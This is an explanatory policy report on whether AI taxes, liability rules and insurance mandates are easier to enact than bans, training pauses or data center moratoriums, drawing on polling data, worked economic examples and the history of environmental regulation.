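# Are taxes, liability and insurance rules for AI easier to enact than bans and pauses?

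## What is being compared, and what "feasible" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies train them in very large data centers. Some people want those companies to go more slowly, so that safety researchers, lawmakers and workers have more time to prepare for what the models can do. A government could slow them with a *cost-raising brake*, which is a tax, liability rule or insurance duty that makes AI development more expensive without forbidding it. It could also use a *prohibition*, which is a rule that forbids an activity either permanently (a ban) or for a time (a pause or moratorium).

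Advocates of slowing AI often hear that taxes, liability and insurance rules are the realistic option, because they resemble the ordinary tools of a market economy. Whether that is true matters to anyone with a limited budget and few friendly legislators. A campaign slows nothing if it spends two years on a ban that never passes, or wins a tax too small for any company to notice. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the case for building the ability to brake "quite strong" and says the hard questions are whether particular restraints are feasible and desirable. Its author is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international action, though still fairly pessimistic about both.

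### Measures that raise the cost

A *compute tax* is a tax on the computing power, or compute, used to train or run AI models. It could be charged per FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The total number of FLOP in a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, measures the run's size. The tax makes experiments and training runs more expensive, so companies run fewer or smaller ones and investors build less capacity. The economist Simon Johnson, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), calls it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect much the same effect but consider it a drawback, comparing the tax to one on steel during the industrial revolution. One weakness is that the tax rewards efficiency. As Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position*, a provider that learns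 to produce the same output with half the FLOP pays half the tax. The tax therefore also encourages companies to develop better algorithms, which can work against efforts to slow the growth of capabilities.

A *token tax* is a tax on the units of text or data that a model processes or produces. Providers already bill by these units, called tokens, and Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage on top of the bill: at a rate of 10 percent, a provider that charges $1 for tokens owes the government $0.10. Such a tax reaches frontier research only by a detour. Higher prices reduce sales, lower sales reduce revenue, and companies then have less to invest in the next model. The Substack writer felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, accepts that this loop exists but considers it a poor way to control capabilities. The tax's own advocates weaken the loop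 further. Both Irwin and colleagues and Korinek and Lockwood would exempt sales to other businesses, precisely so that the tax does not discourage investment in AI. There is also a problem of measurement, which Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, point out: each company defines its own tokens, so Congress would be taxing a quantity that the taxpayer controls. (Public debate often blurs the two taxes. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* assumes that governments would assess a compute tax in tokens.)

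An excise tax falls on one particular good, input or activity, as taxes on tobacco and gasoline do. A *data center excise tax* falls on a data center's revenue, energy use or size. It makes computing capacity more expensive to own and rent, so companies build fewer data centers and compute for training becomes scarcer. The tax also applies to ordinary cloud storage and web hosting unless the law exempts them. Slowing AI development need not be the tax's purpose. A Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper on one such tax predicts that it would fall most heavily on the "hyperscalers", the firms that own the largest data centers, and adds that construction "is not slowing down".

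Liability rules decide who pays after a harm. Under *negligence*, the injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the developer has to pay for harm it caused whether or not it was careless. Either rule adds expected damages to the cost of releasing a model. A company can avoid liability for negligence by taking precautions, which slow it only by the time testing takes. Under strict liability, precautions reduce the expected damages but never eliminate them, so the company also has a reason to release less. But damages are paid late, if at all. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that the copyright suit over Google's digitized library books took ten years, and Google won. He also expects companies, given the chance, to put a risky AI program into a separate corporate shell to limit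 what a court can collect, as they did with asbestos. Even without a shell, the damages collected after a catastrophe would be limited, because no company can pay more than it owns.

An *insurance mandate* is a legal duty to hold cover for specified harms before developing or releasing a model. The developer pays a premium now instead of facing an uncertain future bill, and the insurer's money is available for claims when the developer's own runs out. The premium slows development as a tax does. The insurer may also require tests or audits first, and how long those take depends on the harms the law lists and the amount of cover it requires. Insurers usually price a risk from past losses, but the worst harms people fear from frontier AI have no loss record.

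### Measures that forbid

A *ban on a class of system* makes it illegal to build or sell a specified kind of AI. The European Union's AI Act already bans some activities as unacceptably risky, but those bans cover particular uses of AI, not the training of powerful models. A ban aimed at the frontier would have to name a kind of system that companies hope to build, such as one that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. It would slow development because companies would have no reason to invest in research if they couldn't legally sell the resulting product. Its effect would depend on how the law defined the banned system. Avi-Yonah doubts that a legislature can write a single classification of AI that stays right as the technology changes.

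A *pause above a training-compute threshold* forbids training runs larger than a set number of FLOP, for example 10²⁷. The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, instead set its limit by capability, calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. A compute threshold directly stops the gains that come from larger training runs, but it allows research below the threshold to continue. An estimate cited by felipecalerof, covering one company in one year, puts final training runs at only about a tenth of research and development compute. The other nine tenths could still be used to develop better algorithms throughout the pause.

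A *moratorium on building data centers* temporarily stops new construction. Existing sites keep running, so the moratorium affects frontier AI only once companies would have needed the data centers they could not start building. It also limits computing power for all kinds of AI, including chatbots, frontier training and specialized scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

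### Where a price becomes a ban

The difference between the two kinds is one of degree. Suppose a data center pays a 4 percent tax on its gross receipts, meaning its sales before any costs are deducted. An operator with sales of $100 and costs of $90 makes a profit of $10, and the $4 tax takes 40 percent of it. If costs are $98, the profit is $2 and the tax is 200 percent of it. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, use these two percentages to warn that a rate that sounds low can be very high in practice. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, gives a similar warning. Both warnings come from opponents of the tax, and the calculation assumes that the operator cannot pass the tax on to customers. If it cannot, the operator with costs of $98 closes, just as it would under a ban.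 An insurance mandate has the same effect if no insurer will write the policy, and liability can too if the possible damages deter every investor.

Conversely, a ban works as a fee if an agency can license exceptions and gives a license to every applicant who files the forms and pays the charge.

felipecalerof describes two remaining differences between a tax and a ceiling. A tax fixes what a company pays for each unit of compute but not how much it will buy, while a ceiling fixes the amount but not what the restriction will cost the industry. They also weaken over time in different ways. As AI becomes more profitable, companies will pay a constant tax more readily, so it will slow them less unless lawmakers keep raising the rate. A fixed ceiling gets harder to enforce every year because better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to exceed.

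### Three parts of feasibility

People who call a measure feasible usually mean that it could pass. For someone who wants frontier AI slowed, feasibility also depends on how stringent the enacted law is and how long it lasts before it expires or a later legislature repeals it. A measure's *stringency* is how strongly it would slow the activity it targets if the authorities enforced it fully. Bills lose stringency through lower rates, higher thresholds and exemptions, and *dilution* is the loss between the first draft and the enacted form.

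A measure can be enacted and still have limited effect. In June 2026, Virginia's legislature approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, the rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax ends after two years, and the state refunds whatever it collects above $600 million a year. Once the industry reaches that sum, using more electricity doesn't increase the total tax it pays for the year.

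A single product brings the parts together:

**expected slowing = chance of enactment × delay if enacted × share of that delay that survives repeal, evasion and leakage**

The chance of enactment and the surviving share each run from zero to one. The delay is how many months later companies reach a given level of capability than they otherwise would, and it depends on how strict the measure still is after dilution. The surviving share is the fraction of that delay left after repeal, expiry and evasion. A company might evade a measure by booking research compute as customer use, or avoid a token tax by running an openly available model on its own machines. *Leakage* is the share of a restricted activity that moves to a place without the restriction. Because the terms multiply, a measure with a tenth of another's chance of passing has to deliver ten times the surviving delay to be worth as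 much.

The formula's terms depend on one another. A stricter bill would cause more delay and therefore attracts more opposition, and a heavier tax gives companies more reason to leave. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move where tax rates are lower. All three estimates must therefore describe the same version of a law, rather than pairing the chance of passing a small tax with the delay from a large one. A fair comparison uses the best version of a tax and the best version of a ban. The formula also leaves out how passing one law affects the chances of the next. A weak law may make a stronger one easier to pass later, or it may satisfy the public demand for action and leave no support for a second attempt.

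A month of delay may also be more useful at some times than at others. felipecalerof argues that preparation achieves most in "critical windows", when models are close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study it but do not yet have it. A pause that ends before such a window can achieve very little. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and this unused potential, the "overhang", lets companies train much stronger models as soon as it ends. Progress is then faster than it would have been without the pause, and if this happens during the window, there is less time to prepare. He allows that a restriction lasting years might shrink the overhang, because weaker demand for chips would slow their improvement. The size of these effects is uncertain, but they are reason enough not to treat six months this year as equal to six months at a more dangerous stage.

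### The two claims

This report tests the claim that measures that slow AI by raising its cost are easier to enact than prohibitions, and there are good arguments for it. Faivre and Cen (2026) stress in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a new tax can start quickly because governments already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes and firms already know how to pay them. A tax leaves the technical choices to companies, which can go ahead with a training run if it is worth the extra cost to them. It also raises money that lawmakers can promise to somebody. Committing the revenue to a stated purpose is called *earmarking*. And a tax can begin at a rate hardly anyone minds and rise later, whereas a ban can be tightened gradually only if it includes a threshold that lawmakers can lower.

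Avi-Yonah also cites the history of alcohol in the United States, which banned it, repealed the ban and then taxed it heavily. This is better evidence that bans are hard to keep than that they are hard to enact, because Prohibition did pass, and by constitutional amendment, the hardest route in American law.

Not all market advocates consider these taxes market-friendly, either. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for a think tank that promotes innovation, Ostertag (2026) says that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises serious revenue probably does little to slow AI down. A legislature that comes to rely on the revenue also has a reason to keep the industry growing.

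The rival claim is that a ban is easier to win support for than a tax. "No new data centers in this county" needs no rate, tax base or schedule of exemptions. A ban has costs, including lost investment and more expensive computing, but they don't appear on anyone's bill. Opponents of a tax can put its amount in an advertisement, and American gas stations already show drivers how much of the price goes to the government. In the first line of their case for taxing AI, Faivre and Cen write, "Taxation is an unpopular concept." If voters react more to visible costs than to total costs, a ban could be both stronger and more popular than a tax, and there would be no trade-off between strength and popularity.

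Officeholders may see it differently from voters. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, said her administration had helped craft the data center deal, according to Radio IQ's *Legislators, advocates on Virginia's new data center tax and regulation scheme* (2026). Two weeks after the vote, she was distancing herself from proposals to ban data centers (Rowe, 2026, *Spanberger distances herself from data center ban proposals*). This fits the first claim, though the tax she accepted gives companies little reason to build less.

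## Judging what voters will accept

The argument that voters will accept a ban more readily than a tax depends on voters reacting to the costs they can see. Suppose a government wants to make computing power for AI scarce enough to raise the price of a monthly chatbot subscription from $20 to $22. It can tax each subscription by $2, or it can cap the computing power that companies may use, in which case they will raise the price until demand falls to what they can serve. Customers pay $22 either way, but the tax is clearly the legislators' doing, while the increase under the cap looks like the company's decision. The public is arguably worse off under the cap, because the extra $2 goes to the company instead of the Treasury, but a voter who looks only at the bill won't notice that.

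Voters may also doubt that a tax would work. A ban on large training runs appears to stop them directly, but a tax slows AI only if companies respond to the higher price, and voters can easily imagine a very rich company paying it and carrying on. Even voters who expect the tax to work have to trust the government with the money, which a ban doesn't require.

American gasoline policy fits this account. Congress never raised the federal gasoline tax in the thirty years after 1993, but in 2007 it passed a law requiring better fuel economy from new cars, which also costs drivers money by raising car prices. This example shows what legislators did but doesn't measure public opinion, and a fuel economy standard is not a ban.

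It is not clear how much of the argument applies to AI. Nearly every driver pays the gasoline tax, but AI companies would pay an AI tax, and many voters would never see a bill. In the polling company Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 24 percent of 1,690 American adults said they never use AI tools, and to them an AI tax would be a tax on somebody else. With data centers, the visible cost may even favor a ban. Global Strategy Group polled 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 for Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, and their chief worry was that data centers would use too much energy and raise local utility bills. Someone with that worry can see a construction ban as a way to avoid a cost.

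In a Verasight poll, 49 percent of respondents wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, 15 percent preferred the company, and 35 percent were unsure. But people who trust officials to judge whether a model is dangerous may still expect them to waste the revenue from taxing it.

### A ban compared with what?

The most detailed polling on an AI ban comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for which the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. The institute described three policies and asked respondents to choose between two at a time. Under "no regulation", users of AI would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading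 human control. The "ban", which is really a pause, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63 percent on one question and 21 percent on another, though the same people answered both on the same two days and only the alternative to the ban differed. A campaigner for a pause can truthfully quote the first figure, and an opponent can truthfully quote the second. Which figure is more useful depends on what the legislature will do if the ban fails. The 63 percent is closer to the choice voters face when the likely outcome is no AI law at all, and the 21 percent is closer once a serious safety bill is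 under debate.

The institute interprets the 63 percent as a refusal of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition. That is plausible, but a forced choice can't show that the other side's voters oppose a measure. Someone who would be content with either guardrails or a pause still has to pick one, and if they pick guardrails, they are counted against the pause. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. This is also a conditional prohibition, though it applies at a higher level of capability than "more powerful than today's". People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they see no competing one, so 82 percent probably overestimates how many would vote for such a law.

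The bigger problem for someone choosing between a tax and a ban is that neither guardrails nor "no regulation" is a measure that slows AI by raising its cost. The institute offered respondents no tax or insurance mandate, and it mentioned liability only in the "no regulation" option, where users bear it instead of developers. The 66 to 21 result in favor of guardrails therefore doesn't show that voters prefer market-friendly measures to bans. Guardrails are also commands, and their strictness is unclear. Supporters of regulation, whose case the institute's report summarizes, argue that no one has yet solved the problem of keeping AI under human control. If they are right, guardrails that legally required companies to solve it before releasing a model could stop releases altogether.

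Respondents also weren't told the drawbacks of either policy. They read a description of each and chose. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", and many of its other questions do include critics' arguments, but the wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows none in these three.

The toplines also show a wider partisan gap than the institute reports. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. The institute calls partisan differences negligible and puts the widest gap, over export controls, at 11 points. When the choice was between guardrails and no regulation, the gap was only 5 points. A sponsor of a pause who needs votes from both parties should pay more attention to the 56 percent support among Republicans than to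 the overall figure.

That gap may be new. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes a January 2025 poll of 1,228 people by the institute. In that poll, 48 percent preferred a ban on developing more powerful AI to no regulation, and 18 percent preferred no regulation. Democrats and Republicans were a point apart. By June 2026, support for the ban had risen 15 points while support for no regulation had hardly changed, so on balance the ban gained supporters from people without a preference. Support for the ban rose by 26 points among Democrats and by 8 among Republicans. Differences in wording or sampling could explain part of this, and party subgroups have wide margins of error.

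### Taxes on a list and taxes on their own

When Verasight asked about a tax and a ban in one question, more than twice as many people chose the tax. For *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a survey it funded itself, Verasight gave 1,000 adults a list of seven ideas between June 3 and 8 and told them to check every one they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. The most popular idea, checked by 39.9 percent, was to tax AI companies and data centers and pay the revenue to all Americans as a dividend, while 17.7 percent checked a ban.

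This is the best polling evidence that taxes are more popular, but it is weak. The ban on the list was "Ban the use of AI", with strict enforcement. It would have applied to every chatbot and spam filter in the country, whereas a pause on frontier training would leave existing products on sale. The tax had no stated rate, so respondents could imagine a small one. It also came with a payment to the respondent, so the 39.9 percent figure doesn't separate support for the tax from support for the payment.

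Another item on the list, removing tax breaks and other incentives for data centers, allows a rough comparison because it would raise companies' costs without promising anyone a dividend. It was checked by 35.9 percent, and the 4-point difference is small enough to be chance. Perhaps many people want AI companies to pay more even if they get no share of the money themselves, although ending a tax break is easier to defend as fair than imposing a new tax.

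The format also matters, because someone who leaves a box unchecked on a list where people may check anything doesn't necessarily oppose the measure. The 60 percent who left the tax unchecked include people who had never thought about it and people who cared more about free retraining, which 37.3 percent checked. Support is usually much higher when a poll asks about one measure at a time, with "support" and "oppose" as the answers. Later in June, in the survey of 1,690 adults, Verasight asked this way about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told a random half of respondents that the proposal came from Sanders and the other half only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it.

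Respondents could not answer "not sure", which pushes up both support and opposition, and they were not told of any cost to anyone outside the companies. Still, about two thirds accepted a transfer of half the stock, which is a far heavier burden than any ordinary tax. This is evidence against the idea that voters are generally averse to charging AI companies.

On the same answer scale, however, 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". In early June a tax beat a ban by 22 points in Verasight's polling, and two weeks later a power to block releases beat a very large levy by at least 12. The results differed because the proposals did, not because voters had changed their minds about taxes and prohibitions. In the first survey, the prohibition covered all AI and the levy came with a dividend. In the second, the prohibition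 applied only to systems already found to be risky, and few people will defend releasing those. Differences this large can easily outweigh any effect of whether a proposal is a tax or a ban.

### Data centers close to home

Opposition to local data centers has grown while opinion about AI in general has changed little. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 61 percent of 1,320 adult U.S. citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19 opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Support fell from 21 to 14 percent. Over the same period, the share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two thirds, and the share who expect AI to harm the country did not change significantly.

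People who use AI heavily are much less pessimistic about it than people who never use it, but they oppose local data centers almost as often (60 percent compared with 64 percent). The 12-point rise therefore seems unlikely to reflect a growing wish to slow frontier AI. The question also didn't mention any specific policy. A resident who objects to a data center nearby may be happy for a company to build it in the next state, where it would train the same models.

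Other pollsters have found much less opposition. In Navigator Research's December poll, 36 percent supported a data center in their community, 32 percent opposed it and 32 percent were unsure. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, found 38 percent in support of a data center near their home and 34 percent against, according to the news site Axios. The difference between Navigator's 32 percent and Annenberg's 49 and 61 percent is not reliable evidence of a trend, because Annenberg offered "neither support nor oppose" as an answer, Navigator offered "unsure", and the pollsters recruited different people. Annenberg's 12-point rise is more trustworthy than any comparison across firms because its two surveys asked the same question of similar samples a few months apart.

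Milltown's poll is more informative about the moratorium. Nearly half of its respondents supported a temporary ban on construction, and 16 percent opposed one. The firm's clients have little reason to welcome that result, so it is harder to dismiss as biased toward whoever paid for it. Support for the ban was well above the 34 percent who would oppose a data center near home, so at least a tenth of respondents must have supported the ban without opposing a data center near them. Axios takes this as a sign that many voters are wary of the pace and terms of construction rather than of data centers themselves.

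Such supporters may accept data centers on better terms. The AI Policy Institute tested this by polling the same local ban against two alternatives. The ban won by 57 percent to 21 against data centers with no AI-specific rules, but lost by 38 percent to 47 against data centers whose AI systems had to follow guardrails. The margin of error is 4.2 points on each figure and nearly 8 points on the gap between them, so the guardrails' 9-point lead barely exceeds it. Among Democrats, the ban and the guardrails tied at 44 percent.

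These guardrails covered AI safety, security, transparency and protections such as worker retraining. They did nothing about electricity bills, the top worry in Navigator Research's poll, but support for the ban still fell 19 points. Some of that drop may have little to do with what the guardrails contained, since a middle option attracts people who dislike both extremes. The result should still concern anyone who hopes to slow AI through local moratoriums, because much of the support for them depends on the alternative being bad, and companies can improve the alternative. A developer that pays for its own grid connection and funds a training program may win over enough residents to build as much as it had planned.

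### Polls that mention a cost

Most respondents still support regulation when pollsters mention a drawback, at least for the drawbacks tested so far. In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question included a warning that the United States might lose its lead in AI to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The University of Maryland (2025) found respondents receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties went on to favor all five congressional proposals it tested.

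Losing innovation or the lead over China would hurt the country as a whole, but a respondent can accept that without expecting to give up anything personally. So these polls are a poor guide to how the same person would vote on a measure that adds $2 to a monthly bill. They do suggest that a warning about China alone is not enough to turn a majority against regulation.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on what people want from AI rules. The researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either government or technology firms, and applied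 either nationally or internationally. Because the features were combined at random, the researchers can separate the effect of each one from the effects of the others.

Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They were 2.9 points more likely to choose one with international rather than national rules, and 2.9 points less likely to choose one written by technology firms rather than government. On these estimates, people would choose a national, industry-written proposal to promote innovation about 41 percent of the time, and an international, government-written proposal for safety about 59 percent of the time. Roughly two in five respondents, both in the United States and overall, failed a demanding attention check, but the results held among those who passed.

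The experiment can't show whether voters prefer taxes or bans, because its proposals specified neither a policy instrument nor a cost. A safety proposal could have been a tax, a pause or a labeling rule. But a secondary finding may be useful to campaigners. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it would help explain why a measure can poll well but have few sponsors, since legislators, their donors and their advisers mostly belong to the first group.

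### The missing experiment

A brief search turned up no experiment that varies the instrument (tax, liability, insurance or ban) while holding constant how much it would slow AI. Any claim that voters prefer one of these instruments to another of equal strength is therefore a guess. None of the polls above covers strict liability for developers or an insurance mandate.

The experiment would not be difficult to run. Each respondent reads about one of four measures, chosen at random: a compute tax on large training runs, strict liability for developers, an insurance mandate, or a pause on training runs above a compute threshold. Every version describes the measure's effect in the same sentence, such as "Experts expect this to delay the next generation of AI models by about a year." Half of the respondents also read that the measure would raise the price of a typical AI subscription from $20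 to $22 a month. Everyone then says whether they support the measure, oppose it or are not sure. The alternative in every version is to leave the law as it is.

The question should say that the tax revenue goes to the general budget, because a dividend would bring back the problem with Verasight's list and the effect of earmarking needs its own experiment. Afterwards, respondents should say how long a delay they actually expect and whether they think they would pay more themselves. Some people will not believe that a tax could delay anything by a year, even if the question says experts expect it to. If those people make up most of the tax's opponents, the opposition comes mainly from doubt that the tax would work rather than dislike of its cost.

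Testing four measures, each with and without the price, requires eight groups. With 784 people in each, or 6,272 in total, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between any two measures, assuming support near 50 percent and a simple random sample. It would have the same chance of detecting a 10-point effect of the price on the gap in support between the tax and the pause. Weighting the sample would raise the number needed above 6,272, but Lundgren and Tallberg recruited more than twice that many people.

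If voters prefer the pause to the tax only when the price is hidden, the visible-cost argument is right, but the pause could lose its advantage once opponents advertise its price. If voters still prefer the pause when they see the price, that would suggest another reason, such as doubt that taxes work or distrust of how governments spend. If they prefer the tax whether or not they see the price, its advocates would have the evidence they now lack.

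Giving the policies the same delay and price is somewhat artificial. A real pause on new training runs might not raise the price of today's subscriptions, and a realistic comparison would then favor the pause more than the experiment does. Delay and price still need to be held equal, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether voters prefer the instrument itself or just the cheaper policy.

A campaign would also want to know how quickly support falls as a measure becomes stricter. The researchers could add versions with a one-month delay and a proportionally smaller price increase, but this would double the sample. A tax might be popular with a one-month delay and lose badly with a one-year delay, while support for a pause hardly changes. In that case, a poll on the small tax would not help predict how people would vote on a tax large enough to matter.

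## Judging which companies will fight which measure

In the subscription example, the extra $2 went to the Treasury under the tax and to the company under the cap. The company will notice that difference even if voters overlook it. In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock based a theory of lobbying on it to explain why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists would rather tax it. Yohe's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* summarizes their answer as being that the affected firms prefer direct limits and have the means to press politicians for them.

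If AI companies behave the same way, they may fight a tax harder than the alternative, even if advocates chose the tax because it looked friendlier to business.

### The same cut by quota and by tax

Suppose three AI developers each sell 100 units of computing a month at $10 a unit. Each pays $500 a month for buildings and chips, however much it sells. Each uses its cheapest capacity first, so every additional unit costs slightly more to run. The 80th costs $8 and the 100th costs $10. Running costs total $500 for 100 units and $320 for 80. At 100 units, each company spends $1,000 and earns $1,000, so it breaks even.

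The government now wants 20 percent less computing, and customers will pay $12 a unit for the smaller quantity. The government can either give each company a quota of 80 units or tax each unit $4. With the tax, each company stops expanding at 80 units, because its next unit would cost $8 plus the $4 tax, which equals the price.

| Per company, per month | No measure | Quota | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
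| Units sold | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Price per unit | $10 | $12 | $12 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $960 | $960 |
| Fixed and running costs | $1,000 | $820 | $820 |
| Tax paid | $0 | $0 | $320 |
| Profit | $0 | $140 | –$180 |

Computing falls by the same amount either way, but each company gains $140 under the quota and loses $180 under the tax. With the quota, the government is in effect running a cartel that the companies could not easily have arranged themselves. At $12 a unit, each would want to sell more, and an agreement not to would normally break antitrust law.

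The result depends on who keeps the extra money that customers pay. If the government auctioned the 240 permits instead of giving them away, the companies would bid up to $4 for each one and end up as badly off as under the tax. If it taxed the companies but sent each one a fixed payment of $320, they would do as well as under the quota. An advocate should therefore expect companies to oppose a cap on training compute much more strongly if they have to buy their allowances than if they get them free.

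American environmental policy fits this part of the theory. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins report in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (1997) that when the United States did use market-based measures against pollution, it nearly always chose tradable permits and gave them free to existing polluters. The chemical company DuPont supported free permits for CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, and opposed auctioning the permits.

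The theory is less useful for predicting how companies will respond to bans, because a limit loses its advantage over a tax when it becomes a ban. Suppose the government wants a 70 percent cut in computing, and the price keeps rising by $1 for every 30 units withdrawn. Each company then loses $35 a month under a quota and $455 under a tax, so companies still prefer the quota but no longer welcome it. If the government wants no computing, each company loses its $500 of fixed costs whether the law forbids sales or taxes them so heavily that they stop.

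There is little direct evidence that firms lobby this way. Keohane and colleagues found almost no studies of it. Most researchers had tested whether regulation makes firms more profitable, and they disagreed. One study found that federal limits on cotton dust raised the stock market value of cotton producers, and a more comprehensive study found the opposite. *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (Main and Baird, 1976) identified an error in Buchanan and Tullock's analysis of a two-party case, but the example above doesn't rely on that case.

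### Why legislators may prefer limits too

Keohane and colleagues argue that legislators, as well as companies, have reasons to prefer a standard, meaning a direct limit on what each source may emit, over a tax. Many legislators trained as lawyers and are used to writing rules. The cost of a standard is also hidden in the price of goods, as in the argument about voters and visible costs. And legislators care a great deal about which districts will bear the cost, which is harder to predict under a tax because each firm can decide whether to cut pollution or pay.

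A strict standard also makes a good slogan, and legislators can pair it with exemptions or weak enforcement that few voters will notice, as Congress has done several times with environmental laws. A limit that is easier to enact for this reason may do little to delay AI development.

This history weakens the claim that market-friendly measures are the politically realistic ones. Economists had recommended pollution taxes for decades, but American legislators mostly passed standards instead. European governments adopted more environmental taxes, but typically at rates too low to reduce pollution. The history doesn't show that prohibitions are easy to pass, though, because most of the American standards let factories keep running, while a pause would stop frontier training.

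### Where AI differs from pollution

A full pause on training would not raise the prices the paused companies can charge. They sell access to finished models, which would stay on the market during the pause and become no scarcer. The leading company might still benefit, because it would keep its lead and save the cost of the next training run. But investors value frontier developers largely for products that don't exist yet, and Keohane and colleagues expect firms with ambitious plans to want weak barriers to growth.

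Foreign rivals further weaken the case for a quota. If companies abroad supply the missing 60 units at $10, the price doesn't rise, and the quota costs each domestic company $20 instead of earning it $140. A tax of only $2 a unit would produce the same domestic cut, but it would cost each company $180. The companies would still prefer the quota to the tax, but would most prefer no measure.

Companies in the same industry can also disagree about a measure. DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries, the largest CFC producers, eventually supported a ban, largely because they were best placed to develop substitutes. When the government reduced lead in gasoline through tradable permits, refiners with large plants supported the program because removing lead cost them relatively little, and refiners with small plants fought it. An AI developer might likewise accept a costly safety rule that would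 cost its competitors more. However, legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water pollution controls whether or not that producer would have gained an advantage over its rivals.

### One argument against both measures

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published Ostertag's case against a compute tax, opposed a construction pause on the same grounds. Ostertag argues that a tax would send AI investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. After New York paused construction of large data centers in July 2026, ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, warned of "pushing that investment overseas" (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*).

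The argument applies to anything that makes building in one place less attractive, so its use against both measures doesn't show which one the industry fears more. It is stronger against a one-year state moratorium, because a company can avoid that by building in another state, as another executive quoted by Higgins expected. To avoid a federal compute tax, a company would have to leave the country, and even that might not work if the tax applied to computing bought abroad.

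A moratorium on data centers is closer to Buchanan and Tullock's quota than a pause on training is, because existing sites keep operating, new competitors can't open, and the price of computing should rise. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, still attacked the national moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed, even though owners of existing sites might benefit from one. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, the group said the moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs, drain local tax revenue and raise costs for families. It also said that data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023.

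Those totals greatly overstate what a moratorium puts at risk, because they describe the existing industry, most of which would keep running. The warning about higher costs is more revealing, because some of that money would go to the owners of existing data centers, yet the coalition still opposed the moratorium. One reason may be that the bill also covered upgrades, so owners would be left with aging equipment. Companies may also expect to earn more by building new data centers than by charging higher prices for the ones they have.

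Opponents of a tax emphasize its size relative to profit. The Cato Institute claims that a "low single-digit" tax on data center revenue, combined with existing taxes, could exceed 100 percent of profits in some parts of the country. Like the earlier receipts tax example, this assumes thin margins and operators that can't raise prices. In the three-company example, customers pay $2 of the $4 tax. Cato also objects to singling out data centers. It wants Congress to repeal the research tax credit for every firm, but not for data centers alone.

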